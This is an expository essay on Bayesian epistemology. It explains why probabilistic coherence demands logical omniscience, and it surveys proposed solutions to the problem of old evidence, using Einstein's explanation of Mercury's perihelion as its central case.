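# Impossible Suppositions and Old Evidence: Two Open Problems for Bayesian Reasoners

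## Bayesian belief and why it demands knowledge of all logic

Bayesian epistemology is a theory of how strongly a person should believe things and how those strengths should change with new evidence. It is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay on probability appeared in 1763. Philosophers of science use it to explain why an experimental result supports a hypothesis, and by how much. It does this well in many cases, but because of its basic rules it does badly at two things people do all the time: counting a fact they have known for years as evidence for a new theory, and thinking through what would follow from something that cannot be true.

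### Credences and how they change

The basic unit of Bayesian belief is the credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A credence of 1 is certainty that a claim is true, and 0 is certainty that it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow is fairly confident that it will.

At any one time a person's credences have to fit together. Picture a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is the real one, with each claim true in some of them and false in the rest. Writing P(A) for the credence in A, the probability axioms are then:

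- Non-negativity: P(A) is never below 0.
- Normalization: if A is true in every possibility, P(A) = 1.
- Additivity: if A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Philosophers call credences that obey these axioms coherent. One immediate consequence is that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1.

People also have credences on a supposition, such as the credence that a match will go ahead given that it rains. The ratio formula ties these conditional credences to the ordinary ones:

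P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), as long as P(B) is not 0.

Of all the credence that sits on B, this is the share that sits on A as well. Change over time then needs just one more rule, conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing else, a person's new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old P(H|E). Bayes' theorem is the ratio formula rearranged:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

The rearranged form is handy because it is often easier to work out how strongly a hypothesis predicts the evidence than to judge directly how strongly the evidence favours the hypothesis.

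Hanti Lin's *Bayesian Epistemology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates the rule with the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919. Einstein's general relativity entails that the Sun's mass bends passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the bending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist began with credence 0.2 in relativity and thought there was some chance of seeing the bending even if relativity was wrong.

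| Possibility | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity true, light bends | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Relativity false, light bends | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Relativity false, light does not bend | 0.6 | 0 |

The observation excludes the last row, so its credence drops to 0. The credences in the other two rows are then multiplied by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Bayes' theorem gives the same credence in relativity: 1 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If the physicist had found the bending more surprising, with 0.04 in the middle row and 0.76 in the last, the credence in relativity would have risen to 0.2 / 0.24, or about 0.83. This matches the common judgement that a theory gains more support when a risky prediction comes true than when a safe one does.

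The rule has two consequences that seem harmless so far. Credences don't change without new evidence. And once the credence in a possibility drops to 0, later rescaling can't raise it, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

The best-known argument that credences should obey the probability axioms comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and it relies on betting. Suppose a person with credence 0.75 in A will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. If the same person has credence 0.30 in not-A, the two credences sum to 1.05, which violates the axioms, and the person will also pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A is false. The tickets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays $100, so the person loses $5 whether or not A is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out,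 a bookie can construct one against any credences that violate the axioms, and in 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that credences obeying the axioms are safe (given some restrictions on the bets). But a person with incoherent credences can refuse to bet, or might meet a bookie who takes the losing side. The argument therefore works better if the sure loss is treated as a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs, rather than as a prediction that the person will lose money.

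In 1998, James Joyce offered an argument based on accuracy, for readers who dislike resting a theory of belief on gambling. If we score each credence by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0, the pair 0.75 and 0.30 scores worse than the coherent pair 0.725 and 0.275. The difference is only 0.00125, but it is the same whether A is true or false.

### Certainty about every theorem

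The problem is that a logical truth is true in every possibility, so normalization gives it credence 1. This applies both to "it will rain or it won't" and to a theorem that would take a thousand pages to prove. Coherence therefore requires what philosophers call logical omniscience, which is certainty of all logical truths and of every consequence of what one is already certain of.

The part about consequences takes a short derivation. Suppose A implies B. Then B can be true in two ways that exclude each other, either along with A or without it, and additivity gives

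P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A).

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). This is common sense for playing cards. Nobody should be more confident that a card is the queen of hearts than that it is a heart.

The same inequality has very strange consequences in mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies it to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so "1+1=2" implies it in the logician's sense. The credence in "1+1=2" therefore cannot exceed the credence in the claim, and anyone certain that 1+1=2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the claim is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the claim gets credence 0. Most people who haven't looked up the digit would give the claim a credence of about 1/10, because there are ten digits and no reason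 to favour any of them, but that credence is incoherent whether the claim is true or false.

How much logic a reasoner has to know depends a little on the wording of the normalization axiom. Some authors require credence 1 only for tautologies, meaning sentences whose truth follows from how words like "and", "not" and "if" work. Others require it for all logical truths, or for all necessary truths. On the narrowest wording a reasoner could stay unsure about the digit of pi, because the logic of "and", "not" and "if" does not settle it. But this retreat doesn't get very far. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, describes a first-year student who has just learned to draw truth tables and has to check Peirce's law:

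((p → q) → p) → p.

A student uses a four-row truth table to check Peirce's law. The student starts unsure and grows more confident as each row comes out true, which is surely sensible. But Peirce's law is a tautology, so every version of the probability axioms requires the student to be certain of it before filling in the first row.

People accepted this requirement partly because, as Pettigrew notes, they first applied the theory to problems like estimating the bias of a coin from twenty tosses. Such problems have few hypotheses, and anyone who understands the setup can see what implies what, so the requirement is easy to meet. The standard arguments for coherence also seem to lead to it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that a bookie can run a Dutch book against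 a reasoner by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

Suppose a reasoner has credence 1/10 that the digit of pi is a 7. The reasoner should then be willing to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookie who has computed the digit can choose a bet that the reasoner is logically certain to lose. If the digit is a 7, the bookie buys the ticket and the reasoner loses 90 cents. If it isn't, the bookie sells the ticket and the reasoner loses 10 cents.

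But this argument seems to prove too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books describes someone who must post odds on a sentence that is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, without knowing which. A guess of 1 or 0 might be right and avoid the loss, but any credence in between guarantees it. So someone who knows nothing about the digit could pass the test by announcing certainty, while someone who picks one in ten is bound to fail. That failure seems to reflect what the bookie knows, and it is only weak evidence that one in ten was an unreasonable credence.

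A defender can reply that logical omniscience is an ideal, and that an ideal can be correct even if nobody lives up to it. Pettigrew accepts a version of this reply, in which the requirement holds only for agents with no limits on computation or storage. Even so, the ideal does not help someone who has to choose a credence before the computation has finished.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Garrabrant and his co-authors use the example of a computer to distinguish the kind of uncertainty that coherence permits from the kind it forbids. The computer has one input wire and one output wire. An onlooker who knows exactly which program it runs can still be unsure of its output in two ways.

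Perhaps the input depends on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see. This is empirical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how the world is. The onlooker can't work out how the coin landed by thinking, so they have to look and then update on what they see by conditionalization. A coherent reasoner can have credence 1/2 in heads before looking.

Or the onlooker may have no doubt about the input, and the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even. The onlooker's uncertainty is then logical, because logic and the program already determine the output and the onlooker just hasn't worked it out. Thinking alone can and should change the onlooker's credence, without any new observation. Coherence rules this out, because it requires the right answer to have had credence 1 from the start.

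Most real ignorance is both empirical and logical. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may be unsure about the steel and about what the equations imply for steel of that kind.

Mathematicians constantly deal with logical uncertainty. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Garrabrant and colleagues report that they felt tempted to raise their credence in the conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and it is hard to see that as a mistake. But a coherent reasoner would already have been certain of Zhang's theorem, and so would have learned nothing from the proof.

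The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this difficulty by 1950. An obvious fix is to let P(A) exceed P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed something like this in 1967, as did Paul Christiano in 2014. This removes the absurd demand about pi, but it leaves open what the credences should be before the reasoner finds a proof, which is when a person needs them most.

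### Mercury's orbit and Fermat's last theorem

By 1915, astronomers had known for at least fifty years that Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, advances at a rate that Newton's theory could not account for. Einstein, who had just worked out general relativity, calculated that it entailed the observed advance. He became more confident in the theory, and nearly everyone agrees that he was right to. Yet he had made no new observation. The data about Mercury were already certain, or close to it, and conditionalizing on something certain leaves every credence unchanged. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and the usual reference is Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence* (1980).

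Fermat's last theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In 1993, before the proof was complete, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if the theorem were false: some elliptic curves (a family of curves with cubic equations) would lack a property called modularity. Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994. Supposing the theorem false now contradicted a proved result, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including 1 = 2. Yet the answer about elliptic curves still seems better than "1 = 2", and it's not obvious why a proof should have changed that. Questions with an impossible supposition are called counterpossible questions, and they matter in practice because mathematicians regularly show that a conjecture is false by working out what would follow if it were true. A Bayesian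 would like to express the better answer as a high conditional credence that non-modular elliptic curves exist, given that the theorem is false. But the condition has credence 0, so the ratio formula would require dividing by 0. For a logically omniscient reasoner, the condition already had credence 0 in 1993.

Garrabrant and colleagues put both abilities on a list of seventeen things one might want from a good reasoner under logical uncertainty. Their algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and refines them over time, satisfies the first twelve. They call its standing on old evidence and counterpossible questions "interesting but unclear" and leave both open. Both problems require a credence where the formulas have already fixed a probability of 1 or 0.

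## How a known fact loses its power to support a theory

Scientists often argue for a new theory from facts that everyone already accepts. Glymour's *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980), a chapter of *Theory and Evidence*, gives three examples. Copernicus argued that the Earth goes round the Sun from observations astronomers had made over millennia, rather than from new predictions. Newton argued for universal gravitation from two of Kepler's laws, which astronomers had before he published. One describes how a planet's speed varies along its orbit, and the other describes how the length of its year depends on its distance from the Sun. The third example, Mercury's orbit, is the one later writers nearly always use.

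Urbain Le Verrier first computed the unexplained part of Mercury's advance in the mid-nineteenth century. Simon Newcomb repeated the calculation around 1890 with new values for the masses of the planets and got a substantially higher figure. The accepted figure is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or less than one degree in 8,000 years. Both men used only the first terms of an infinite series without proving that it converged, so the anomaly might have been a mathematical mistake. In 1912 Eric Doolittle used a different method that did not assume convergence and got almost the same answer as Newcomb.

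Einstein noted that his 1915 derivation of the anomaly had a gap, because he had not proved that his solution to the field equations was the only one. Other physicists still found the derivation extremely persuasive. Glymour conjectures that without it the British would not have mounted the 1919 eclipse expedition.

### The argument

The Bayesian account of support is that E confirms H, for a given person, when P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Glymour's argument applies this to a fact that the person already knows:

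1. The person knew E before anyone introduced H, so P(E) = 1.
2. P(E|H) is then 1 as well. "Not E" has credence 0, so "H and not E" also has credence 0, and all the credence in H sits on possibilities where E is true.
3. By Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E) = 1 × P(H) / 1 = P(H).
4. So P(H|E) is not greater than P(H), and E does not confirm H.

The argument applies whatever E and H are about. Once a person is certain of a fact, it has the same role in the formulas as a tautology such as "it will rain or it won't", which no one would count as evidence for general relativity.

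The invented numbers from the more surprising version of the eclipse example also show how much support relativity loses when the Mercury anomaly is already known. A physicist who has heard of relativity but knows nothing about Mercury's orbit might have P(H) = 0.2, P(E|H) = 1 and P(E|not H) = 0.05, so P(E) = 0.24. Learning of the anomaly would raise her credence in relativity to about 0.83, as in the eclipse example. A physicist in 1915 who also gave relativity a credence of 0.2, but already knew of the anomaly from reading Newcomb and Doolittle, would have stayed at 0.2.

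### Why a little doubt does not help

One could naturally reply that nobody should be completely certain of an astronomical measurement. Before Doolittle's calculation, there was even a good reason for doubt. Suppose the physicist's credence in the anomaly is 0.99. Her credence in relativity given the anomaly is then 0.2 / 0.99, or about 0.202.

| State of the evidence | Credence in E | Credence in H given E | Rise in H |
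|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.24 | 0.833 | 0.633 |
| Nearly certain | 0.99 | 0.202 | 0.002 |
| Certain | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

The rise is tiny because she now expects the anomaly whether or not relativity is true. Of the 0.99 probability she gives the anomaly, only 0.2 comes from possibilities where relativity is true, so the other 0.79 comes from those where it is false. P(E|not H) is therefore 0.79 / 0.8, or 0.9875, up from 0.05.

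Comparing these likelihoods directly doesn't help much. The statistician I. J. Good measured support by the ratio of P(E|H) to P(E|not H), where a ratio of 1 means no support. In the example, this ratio is 20 when the anomaly is new information and about 1.01 when it is nearly certain. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, finds the same drop in several other proposed Bayesian measures.

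A Bayesian who refuses to be fully certain of the evidence can still say that Mercury's orbit supports relativity, without trying to say how much. Even a rise of 0.002 counts as support. This position is consistent, but it is a large concession, because physicists took the anomaly to be strong support and Bayesian theory was meant to explain such judgements.

Glymour considers two more quick replies. The first is that relativity does not entail the exact figure astronomers measured, but it may well entail that the figure lies in a certain interval, which is all the astronomers believed anyway. The second is that an ideal Bayesian would already have thought of every theory, so no theory would be new. Glymour calls this beside the point, because Bayesians hope to explain scientific reasoning by supposing that good scientists are roughly ideal Bayesians, and good scientists do encounter new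 theories.

### Dynamic and static versions

Old evidence poses more than one problem, and a reply to one can leave the others unsolved. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990), Eells separates the cases by whether the theory came before or after the evidence, and by whether the question arises when the theory is new or some time later. The last column uses Sprenger's names for the two aspects of the problem, from *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014).

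| What came first | When the question arises | Eells's name | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | After the evidence is in | Old new evidence | Static |
| Evidence | Some time after the theory appears | Old old evidence | Static |
| Evidence | When the theory appears | New old evidence | Dynamic |

The dynamic problem is about a change of belief. Physicists became more confident in relativity in 1915 because of a fact they already knew, and conditionalizing on that fact cannot produce the change. The same problem arises when someone notices, some time after a theory is proposed, that it explains a familiar fact.

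The static problem concerns support that a theory already has. The bending of starlight in 1919 was new evidence for an existing theory, relativity, and conditionalization handled it well. But a physicist today is certain that starlight bends, so by the formula this fact no longer supports relativity. The physicist would still give it as a reason for believing the theory. The static problem therefore eventually affects all evidence, including evidence that once fitted the Bayesian account.

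Eells also asks whether the theory's inventor designed it to explain the evidence. If so, he thinks the evidence gives it no support, as the Bayesian formula implies. The theory might still draw support from its simplicity, its likeness to other successful theories, or the fact that it would explain the evidence. But it seems hasty to deny that the evidence itself gives any support. If a patient's rash makes a doctor think of a rare disease, the rash is surely some evidence for that disease, even though she chose the diagnosis to fit it. The Mercury case avoids this dispute on the usual account of the history, in which Einstein did not use the anomaly to construct his theory and wrote of having heart palpitations when it followed from the equations.

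For the static problem, Eells distinguishes between confirming a theory and being evidence for it. Confirmation is a one-time event in which someone learns E and becomes more confident in H as a result. E is evidence for H, for that person, if such an event happened in the past. This explains why a physicist who followed the news in 1919 can still cite the eclipse as evidence.

This account works less well for Mercury. Astronomers had no credence in relativity when they learned of the anomaly, so some other event must have raised it. Eells thinks that event was the discovery of a logical connection between the theory and the anomaly. But Sprenger points out that this discovery, rather than the anomaly, then confirmed the theory, so it is unclear why the anomaly itself should count as evidence afterwards.

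The proposal also makes support depend on the order in which a person learned things. In Eells's own example, a theory starts with credence 0.5. It would have 0.7 given E, 0.9 given F, and 0.8 given both. Suppose two people each learn both facts, and so end up with the same credence of 0.8. For the person who learns E first, E raises the credence from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is evidence for the theory. For the person who learns F first, E lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.8, so it is evidence against the theory.

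Eells is only partly troubled by this, but Christensen has a case that is harder to accept. A man wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds deer droppings and becomes almost certain that they do. Soon afterwards he finds a shed antler. The antler seems to be as good a reason for his belief as the droppings, but it barely raises his credence because he was already so confident.

Eells describes a variant, suggested by Brian Skyrms, that does not depend on order. It starts from an initial set of credences and compares the credence in H given all the evidence with the credence in H given all the evidence except E. If leaving E out lowers the credence, E is evidence for H. But in the deer case, leaving out either the antler or the droppings changes the credence very little because the other remains, so neither would count as strong evidence.

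Christensen considers the static problem deeper. Someone who had always known all of logic and considered every possible hypothesis would never face the dynamic problem, because she would have had a credence in relativity before anyone looked at Mercury. But she would still believe some things because of others she was nearly certain of, and the formula would still count those near-certainties as almost no support. A defender of ideal reasoning can therefore blame the dynamic problem on human limits, but not the static one.

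This difference affects which replies are relevant. Proposals based on what someone would have believed without the evidence are aimed mainly at the static problem, while those that treat "the theory entails the evidence" as something new to learn are aimed at the dynamic one.

### A different measure of support

Christensen's own approach to the static problem is to change how we measure support. The usual measure, P(H|E) − P(H), is the amount by which H would rise if the person became certain of E. When E is already at 0.99, it has only 0.01 left to climb, so it can't take H very far. Christensen corrects for this by dividing by the distance left:

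S = [P(H|E) − P(H)] / P(not E).

Some algebra turns this into a simpler form:

S = P(H|E) − P(H|not E).

This measure compares the person's confidence in H if E is true with her confidence in H if E is false. James Joyce also defended a version of it in 1999 as one of several legitimate ways to measure support.

Christensen illustrates it with a fair die that someone has rolled out of sight. Let L be the claim that the number is low (1, 2 or 3) and O the claim that it is odd. Two of the three low numbers are odd and one of the three high numbers is, so S = 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Suppose a glimpse of the die raises the credence in L from 0.5 to 0.99, which raises the credence in O to about 0.663. On the usual measure, L now gives O only about 0.003 of support. But S is still 1/3, because the glimpse did not change how likely an odd number is given either a low number or a high one.

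In the Mercury example with P(E) = 0.99, relativity entails the anomaly, so P(H|not E) = 0 and S is about 0.202. This is a hundred times the rise of 0.002, but hardly more than the physicist's existing credence of 0.2. Another physicist might have had a credence in relativity before she heard about Mercury. If she then becomes 0.99 confident of the anomaly, her credence in relativity rises to about 0.825, and S is 0.833 before and after. So S preserves support that is already reflected in a person's credence in the theory. It gives the physicist of 1915 no reason to move from 0.2, and the dynamic problem remains.

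The measure also fails when P(E) = 1, because "not E" then has credence 0 and calculating P(H|not E) requires dividing by 0. Christensen replies that nobody should be certain of anything that could have been otherwise. Joyce instead uses a theory in which conditional credences can exist even when the condition has credence 0, so a person who is certain of E can still have a credence in H given not E. Sprenger doubts that this helps much if we have to find P(H|not E) by asking what someone would believe if she did not know E.

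John Earman had considered the measure in 1992 and rejected it. If P(E) = 1 and H entails E, then P(H|E) is just P(H) and P(H|not E) is 0 even on the extended definition, so S equals P(H). Every known fact that a theory entails would therefore support it equally. The Mercury anomaly would support relativity no more than any other known consequence of the theory, however trivial.

Christensen thinks the real problem is more general, and he illustrates it with a version of the deer case. The man begins with credence 0.5 that there are deer in the wood. On the new measure, droppings at one spot or an antler at another would each support this hypothesis by about 0.5. When he finds the droppings, the support from the antler falls to almost nothing, because he would now believe there are deer with or without it. When he finds the antler too, the support from the droppings also falls to almost nothing,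 even though both finds are good reasons for his confidence.

Christensen's explanation is that when people judge the antler, they set aside the droppings but keep their general knowledge that deer shed antlers. They separate specific evidence from background beliefs, but a list of credences doesn't show which is which. He concludes that any measure built only from a person's credences will go wrong in cases like this, and he recommends his own measure as a useful tool rather than a correct account of support.

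*A problem for the alternative difference measure of confirmation* (Climenhaga 2012) raises a separate objection. A detective thinks it is 50% likely that a murderer escaped through a forest. If he did, there is a 70% chance that he dropped the weapon there, and if he didn't, there is a 0.1% chance that the weapon is there. The detective finds it in sector 12, one of a hundred equal sectors. She can radio in "the weapon is in the forest" or "the weapon is in sector 12 of the forest". Either report makes it about 99.9% likely that the murderer escaped through the forest, but S is about 0.77 for the vague report and 0.50 for the precise one.

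The gap comes from P(H|not E). Learning that the weapon is not in the forest would count against the hypothesis, while learning that it is not in sector 12 would hardly affect it. A defender of S could say that it measures how much doubt the report removes, and that there was never much doubt about sector 12 in particular. Climenhaga answers that the precise report also rules out the weapon's being outside the forest, so it removes all the doubt that the vague report removes. I. J. Good's ratio, which handles old evidence badly, does well here because it is 700 for both reports.

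### Whether there is a problem at all

Some people who use Bayesian methods think the argument is a mistake. Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, traces the mistake to notation. Let B be everything a person knows apart from E. According to Jefferys, when Glymour writes P(E) = 1, he means P(E|E and B) = 1, which is trivial. If the person then conditionalizes on E, she is using E a second time, so her probabilities don't change. To learn from the anomaly, she should start from P(H|B), which doesn't take E into account, and use E once.

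Jefferys supports this with a simplified example in which there are only two theories, relativity and Newtonian mechanics, and Newtonian mechanics entails that there is no anomaly. The anomaly then logically implies relativity, regardless of when it was observed. But if we set P(E) = 1 and P(H) = 1/2, Glymour's formula leaves the probability of relativity at 1/2, which Jefferys takes as proof that the reasoning is invalid.

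The example doesn't refute Glymour, though. If "not H" implies "not E", the credence in "not H" can't exceed the credence in "not E", which is 0. So in this example, a coherent person who is certain of the anomaly is already certain of relativity, and the starting credence of 1/2 violates the probability axioms. Jefferys makes a stronger argument when he says that the useful calculation starts from credences that leave E out.

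Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a researcher in psychological methods, makes a similar point in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, though he says he is no expert on the subject. Suppose that yesterday a notorious cheat rolled four sixes in seven throws. It seems fine to ask how probable this was if the die was fair and if it was loaded, even though we know it happened. The probability is about 0.016 for a fair die and about 0.27, or 17 times as much, for a die loaded to land on six half the time. These probabilities depend only on the hypotheses about the die, so they stay the same however certain we are about the throws.

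This is how statisticians compare models, and it works well when each model assigns a definite probability to the data. Wagenmakers also argues that the order of discovery is irrelevant. If relativity had come first and astronomers had then measured Mercury's orbit without seeing that it mattered, they would have been in the same position as physicists in 1915. He attributes the problem to researchers not being omniscient. But in doing so he comes close to conceding the dynamic problem, because the standard Bayesian rules assume that a person sees everything a theory implies.

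The factor of 17 also isn't enough to determine how confident we should be that the die is loaded. We need a starting credence that the throws have not influenced. For the die, we can use what we thought of the cheat before yesterday's game. Jefferys likewise requires a credence in relativity set without taking Mercury into account. He acknowledges that this step might raise problems but doesn't discuss them. A physicist who had known about Mercury for years before hearing of relativity never had such a credence.

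## Asking what one would have believed without the evidence

That physicist could still try to work out how confident in relativity she would be if she didn't know about Mercury. The philosopher Colin Howson defended this approach for more than twenty years before giving it up. In *The 'old evidence' problem* (1991), he offers it as an answer to Glymour.

Let K be everything a person knows when she assesses a theory H, and let K − {E} be what remains after deleting the evidence E. On Howson's account, E supports H if P(H|E) is greater than P(H) when both credences are based only on K − {E}. If E is new, K doesn't contain it, so the definition matches the usual one. If E is old, deleting it lets P(E) fall below 1, and E can then raise the credence in H.

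Howson saw this as the correct reading of Bayesian theory rather than a change to it. According to *The Counterfactual Strategy in Resolving the Old Evidence Problem and Its Dilemmas* (Xu, 2025), Howson and Peter Urbach compared the usual calculation to starting from x = 0 and 2x = 3x and concluding that 3/2 = 1. The division rule is sound, but it doesn't apply when x is 0.

For Mercury, let H be relativity, N Newtonian theory and E the anomaly. If these are the only two theories anyone takes seriously, then after the deletion

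P(E) = P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|N) × P(N).

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, gives the unexplained advance observed in Mercury's perihelion as 45 seconds of arc per century, plus or minus 5. Einstein's figure of 43 falls within that margin, so P(E|H) is 1. Newtonian theory predicts none of this advance, so P(E|N) is very small. With invented values of 0.001 for P(E|N) and 0.2 for P(H), P(E) is 0.2008, and the anomaly raises the credence in relativity from 0.2 to about 0.996, which fits the judgement of most physicists.

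### What else has to go

Deleting a belief is harder than the notation makes it look. Charles Chihara objected in 1987 that K may contain two other claims, A and B, that together imply E. Someone who deletes E then has to decide whether to delete A, B or both. In the Mercury example, A could be "Newcomb calculated that there is an anomaly" and B could be "Newcomb's calculation was right".

The choice can make a large difference. In the earlier example, the anomaly raised the physicist's credence in relativity from 0.2 to about 0.83, starting from a state with every trace of the anomaly removed. Suppose instead that she deletes B but keeps A, and that Newcomb's report leaves her 0.9 confident of the anomaly. If the report bears on relativity only through the anomaly, her credence in relativity before adding E back is already 0.9 × 0.833, or 0.75. Adding E back then raises it by about 0.08,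 compared with about 0.63 in the earlier example.

Xu reports two replies from Howson. One is that K is a list of separate claims, which need not include everything they imply, and that an anomaly like Mercury's is logically independent of the other items. A person can therefore cross out E and leave the rest alone. The independence matters because if A and B stay on the list with credence 1 and together imply E, coherence forces P(E) back up to 1.

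Howson's other reply is that when the rest of K makes E likely without implying it, E gives H little support, and that this is the correct verdict. He has a good point when a rival theory makes E likely. If Newton's theory had also predicted the advance of Mercury's perihelion, the advance would have been a poor reason to prefer Einstein's. The reply is less convincing when the rest of K contains a report of E, as in the example, because Newcomb's report makes the anomaly likely without offering a rival explanation of it.

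The history of the anomaly causes a further difficulty. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* (2017), argues that Mercury's anomaly was good evidence for relativity because astronomers had known about it for so long. All the earlier attempts to explain it had been ad hoc, made up just to fit the anomaly. But the claim that astronomers kept failing to explain the anomaly implies that there was one, so deleting E requires deleting that claim too. If Mayo is right, this removes part of what made E strong evidence.

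Howson and Urbach later adopted Satoru Suzuki's formal theory of how to remove a belief. Such theories are usually meant to produce a single new set of beliefs. Fleisher (2021) says in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence* that none has won general acceptance. A well-known proposal by Peter Gärdenfors ranks a person's beliefs by how much they explain and how informative they are, and the person gives up the lowest-ranked ones first. That gives the physicist a reason to choose between A and B, but a different ranking would give a different answer.

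Xu also discusses a proposal by Chen Xiaoping, Li Hongqin and Zhang Jianfeng to delete Newton's theory, not the evidence, from K. They argue that when a new rival appears, the old theory becomes another hypothesis to test. On their view the anomaly was never in K, because scientists tend to set aside an observation that conflicts with an accepted theory. The calculation is then the same as Howson's. Some astronomers may have set the anomaly aside in this way before Doolittle's check of 1912. But for a physicist who had fully accepted the anomaly, P(E) is 1 whether or not she deletes Newton's theory.

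### A history in which nobody knew

Even if there were a clean way to delete E, the question of what a person would have believed without it may still have no answer. Fleisher, following earlier writers, imagines someone whose life was saved by learning E. If she hadn't learned it, she would be dead and have no credences.

Bas van Fraassen (1988), in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, calls proposals like Howson's "alternative priors" solutions and thinks they are hopeless. He asks how the facts about Mercury could have stayed unknown until Einstein had his theory. Astronomers would have had to work very differently for most of a century, which would have required different politics and economics, or a different development of modern science. It is hard to be confident that physicists with that history would have taken Einstein seriously, or would have seen what his theory implied about the planets.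 Moving Einstein back to a time before anyone knew of the anomaly doesn't help, because people in the nineteenth century might not have understood him.

John Earman added that Einstein might never have proposed general relativity if he hadn't known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This is less of a worry for relativity because, according to the usual history, Einstein didn't build the theory from the anomaly. But scientists invent many theories to explain a particular puzzling fact, and they might well not have proposed those theories without knowing the fact.

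Van Fraassen also asks which credences could replace the physicist's present ones. They could be those of any coherent person with different evidence and a different starting point, but that may allow every coherent set of credences, so it doesn't pick one out. They could be credences she can reach by learning more, but conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so she would still be certain of E. If she may instead discard her credences and start over, every coherent set may again be allowed.

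Howson thought that people can often work out what credence they would have had without the evidence. As Xu describes his view, a credence we would have is no more mysterious than one we do have, and in simple cases we can say what it is. Someone who has just seen a coin land heads, heads, tails can easily say how likely that result was beforehand. Xu accepts this for coins but doubts that Einstein could have assigned such a number to Mercury's orbit. Howson and Urbach also argued that all Bayesians rely on hypothetical questions, because a conditional credence is a credence on a supposition. That is true, but in P(H|E) the supposition E is added to what a person believes. To delete E, she would have to become unsure of something she is certain of, and the ratio formula gives her no way to do that.

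Howson's test can give the wrong result even when it is clear what someone would have believed without the evidence. Xu retells a case from Patrick Maher about a successful novelist who takes his popularity as important evidence of his books' literary merit. He knows many unpopular novelists decide that the public has bad taste. If he didn't know that his own books were popular, he might well agree with them, and then he wouldn't count popularity as evidence of merit. Taken literally, the test implies that his popularity is no evidence for him now.

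A defender could answer that the novelist should keep his present view of how taste relates to merit and set aside only the fact that his books are popular. I think this is the best reply, but it changes the question from what the novelist would have believed to what his present standards support without that fact.

### Why Howson changed his mind

In 2017 Howson rejected his own solution. He had defended it as a subjective Bayesian, someone who holds that credences express a person's actual beliefs and need only be coherent. He now argued that a subjective Bayesian has no right to a credence below 1 in something she knows. The squared-distance score from the argument about accuracy shows why. A physicist who is certain of the anomaly but states a credence of 0.24 expects a penalty of 0.76², or about 0.58, whereas she would expect no penalty if she stated a credence of 1. Howson also conceded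 that some evidence is too entangled with other knowledge to remove. Mayo was surprised and wrote to ask whether he had really given up subjective Bayesianism, and he confirmed that he had.

Howson moved to objective Bayesianism, which treats probability as a relation between statements, much like logical implication. P(E|C) is then how plausible the statements in C make E, whether or not anyone already knows E. If C describes the physics of 1915 without the Mercury data, P(E|C) is below 1, and the calculation for Mercury works as before. Earman had objected that a degree of belief must belong to a particular time. Howson answers that this kind of probability doesn't, and that Earman himself set aside known testimony in the same way when he wrote about miracles.

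As with the loaded die, the calculation still needs a starting probability. Howson's counterexample to using Good's ratio alone is a theory that specifies the exact number of heads observed in 100 coin tosses and adds that most of the moon is made of green cheese. If there were 50 heads, that result has probability 1 under this theory and about 0.08 under the theory that the coin is fair. The ratio therefore favors Howson's theory, although nobody would take the tosses as evidence about what the moon is made of.

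Howson thinks the starting probability needn't be exact, because the evidence from Mercury is so strong. With the invented value of 0.001 for P(E|N), the results are:

| Starting probability of relativity | Probability given the anomaly |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 0.910 |
| 0.0001 | 0.091 |

Physicists who initially give relativity a probability of 0.2 or 0.01 end up close together, but one who starts at 0.0001 still thinks it is probably false. Howson therefore needs relativity to start with more than a negligible probability, and he defends this by appealing to qualities such as its simplicity and to the opinion of leading physicists.

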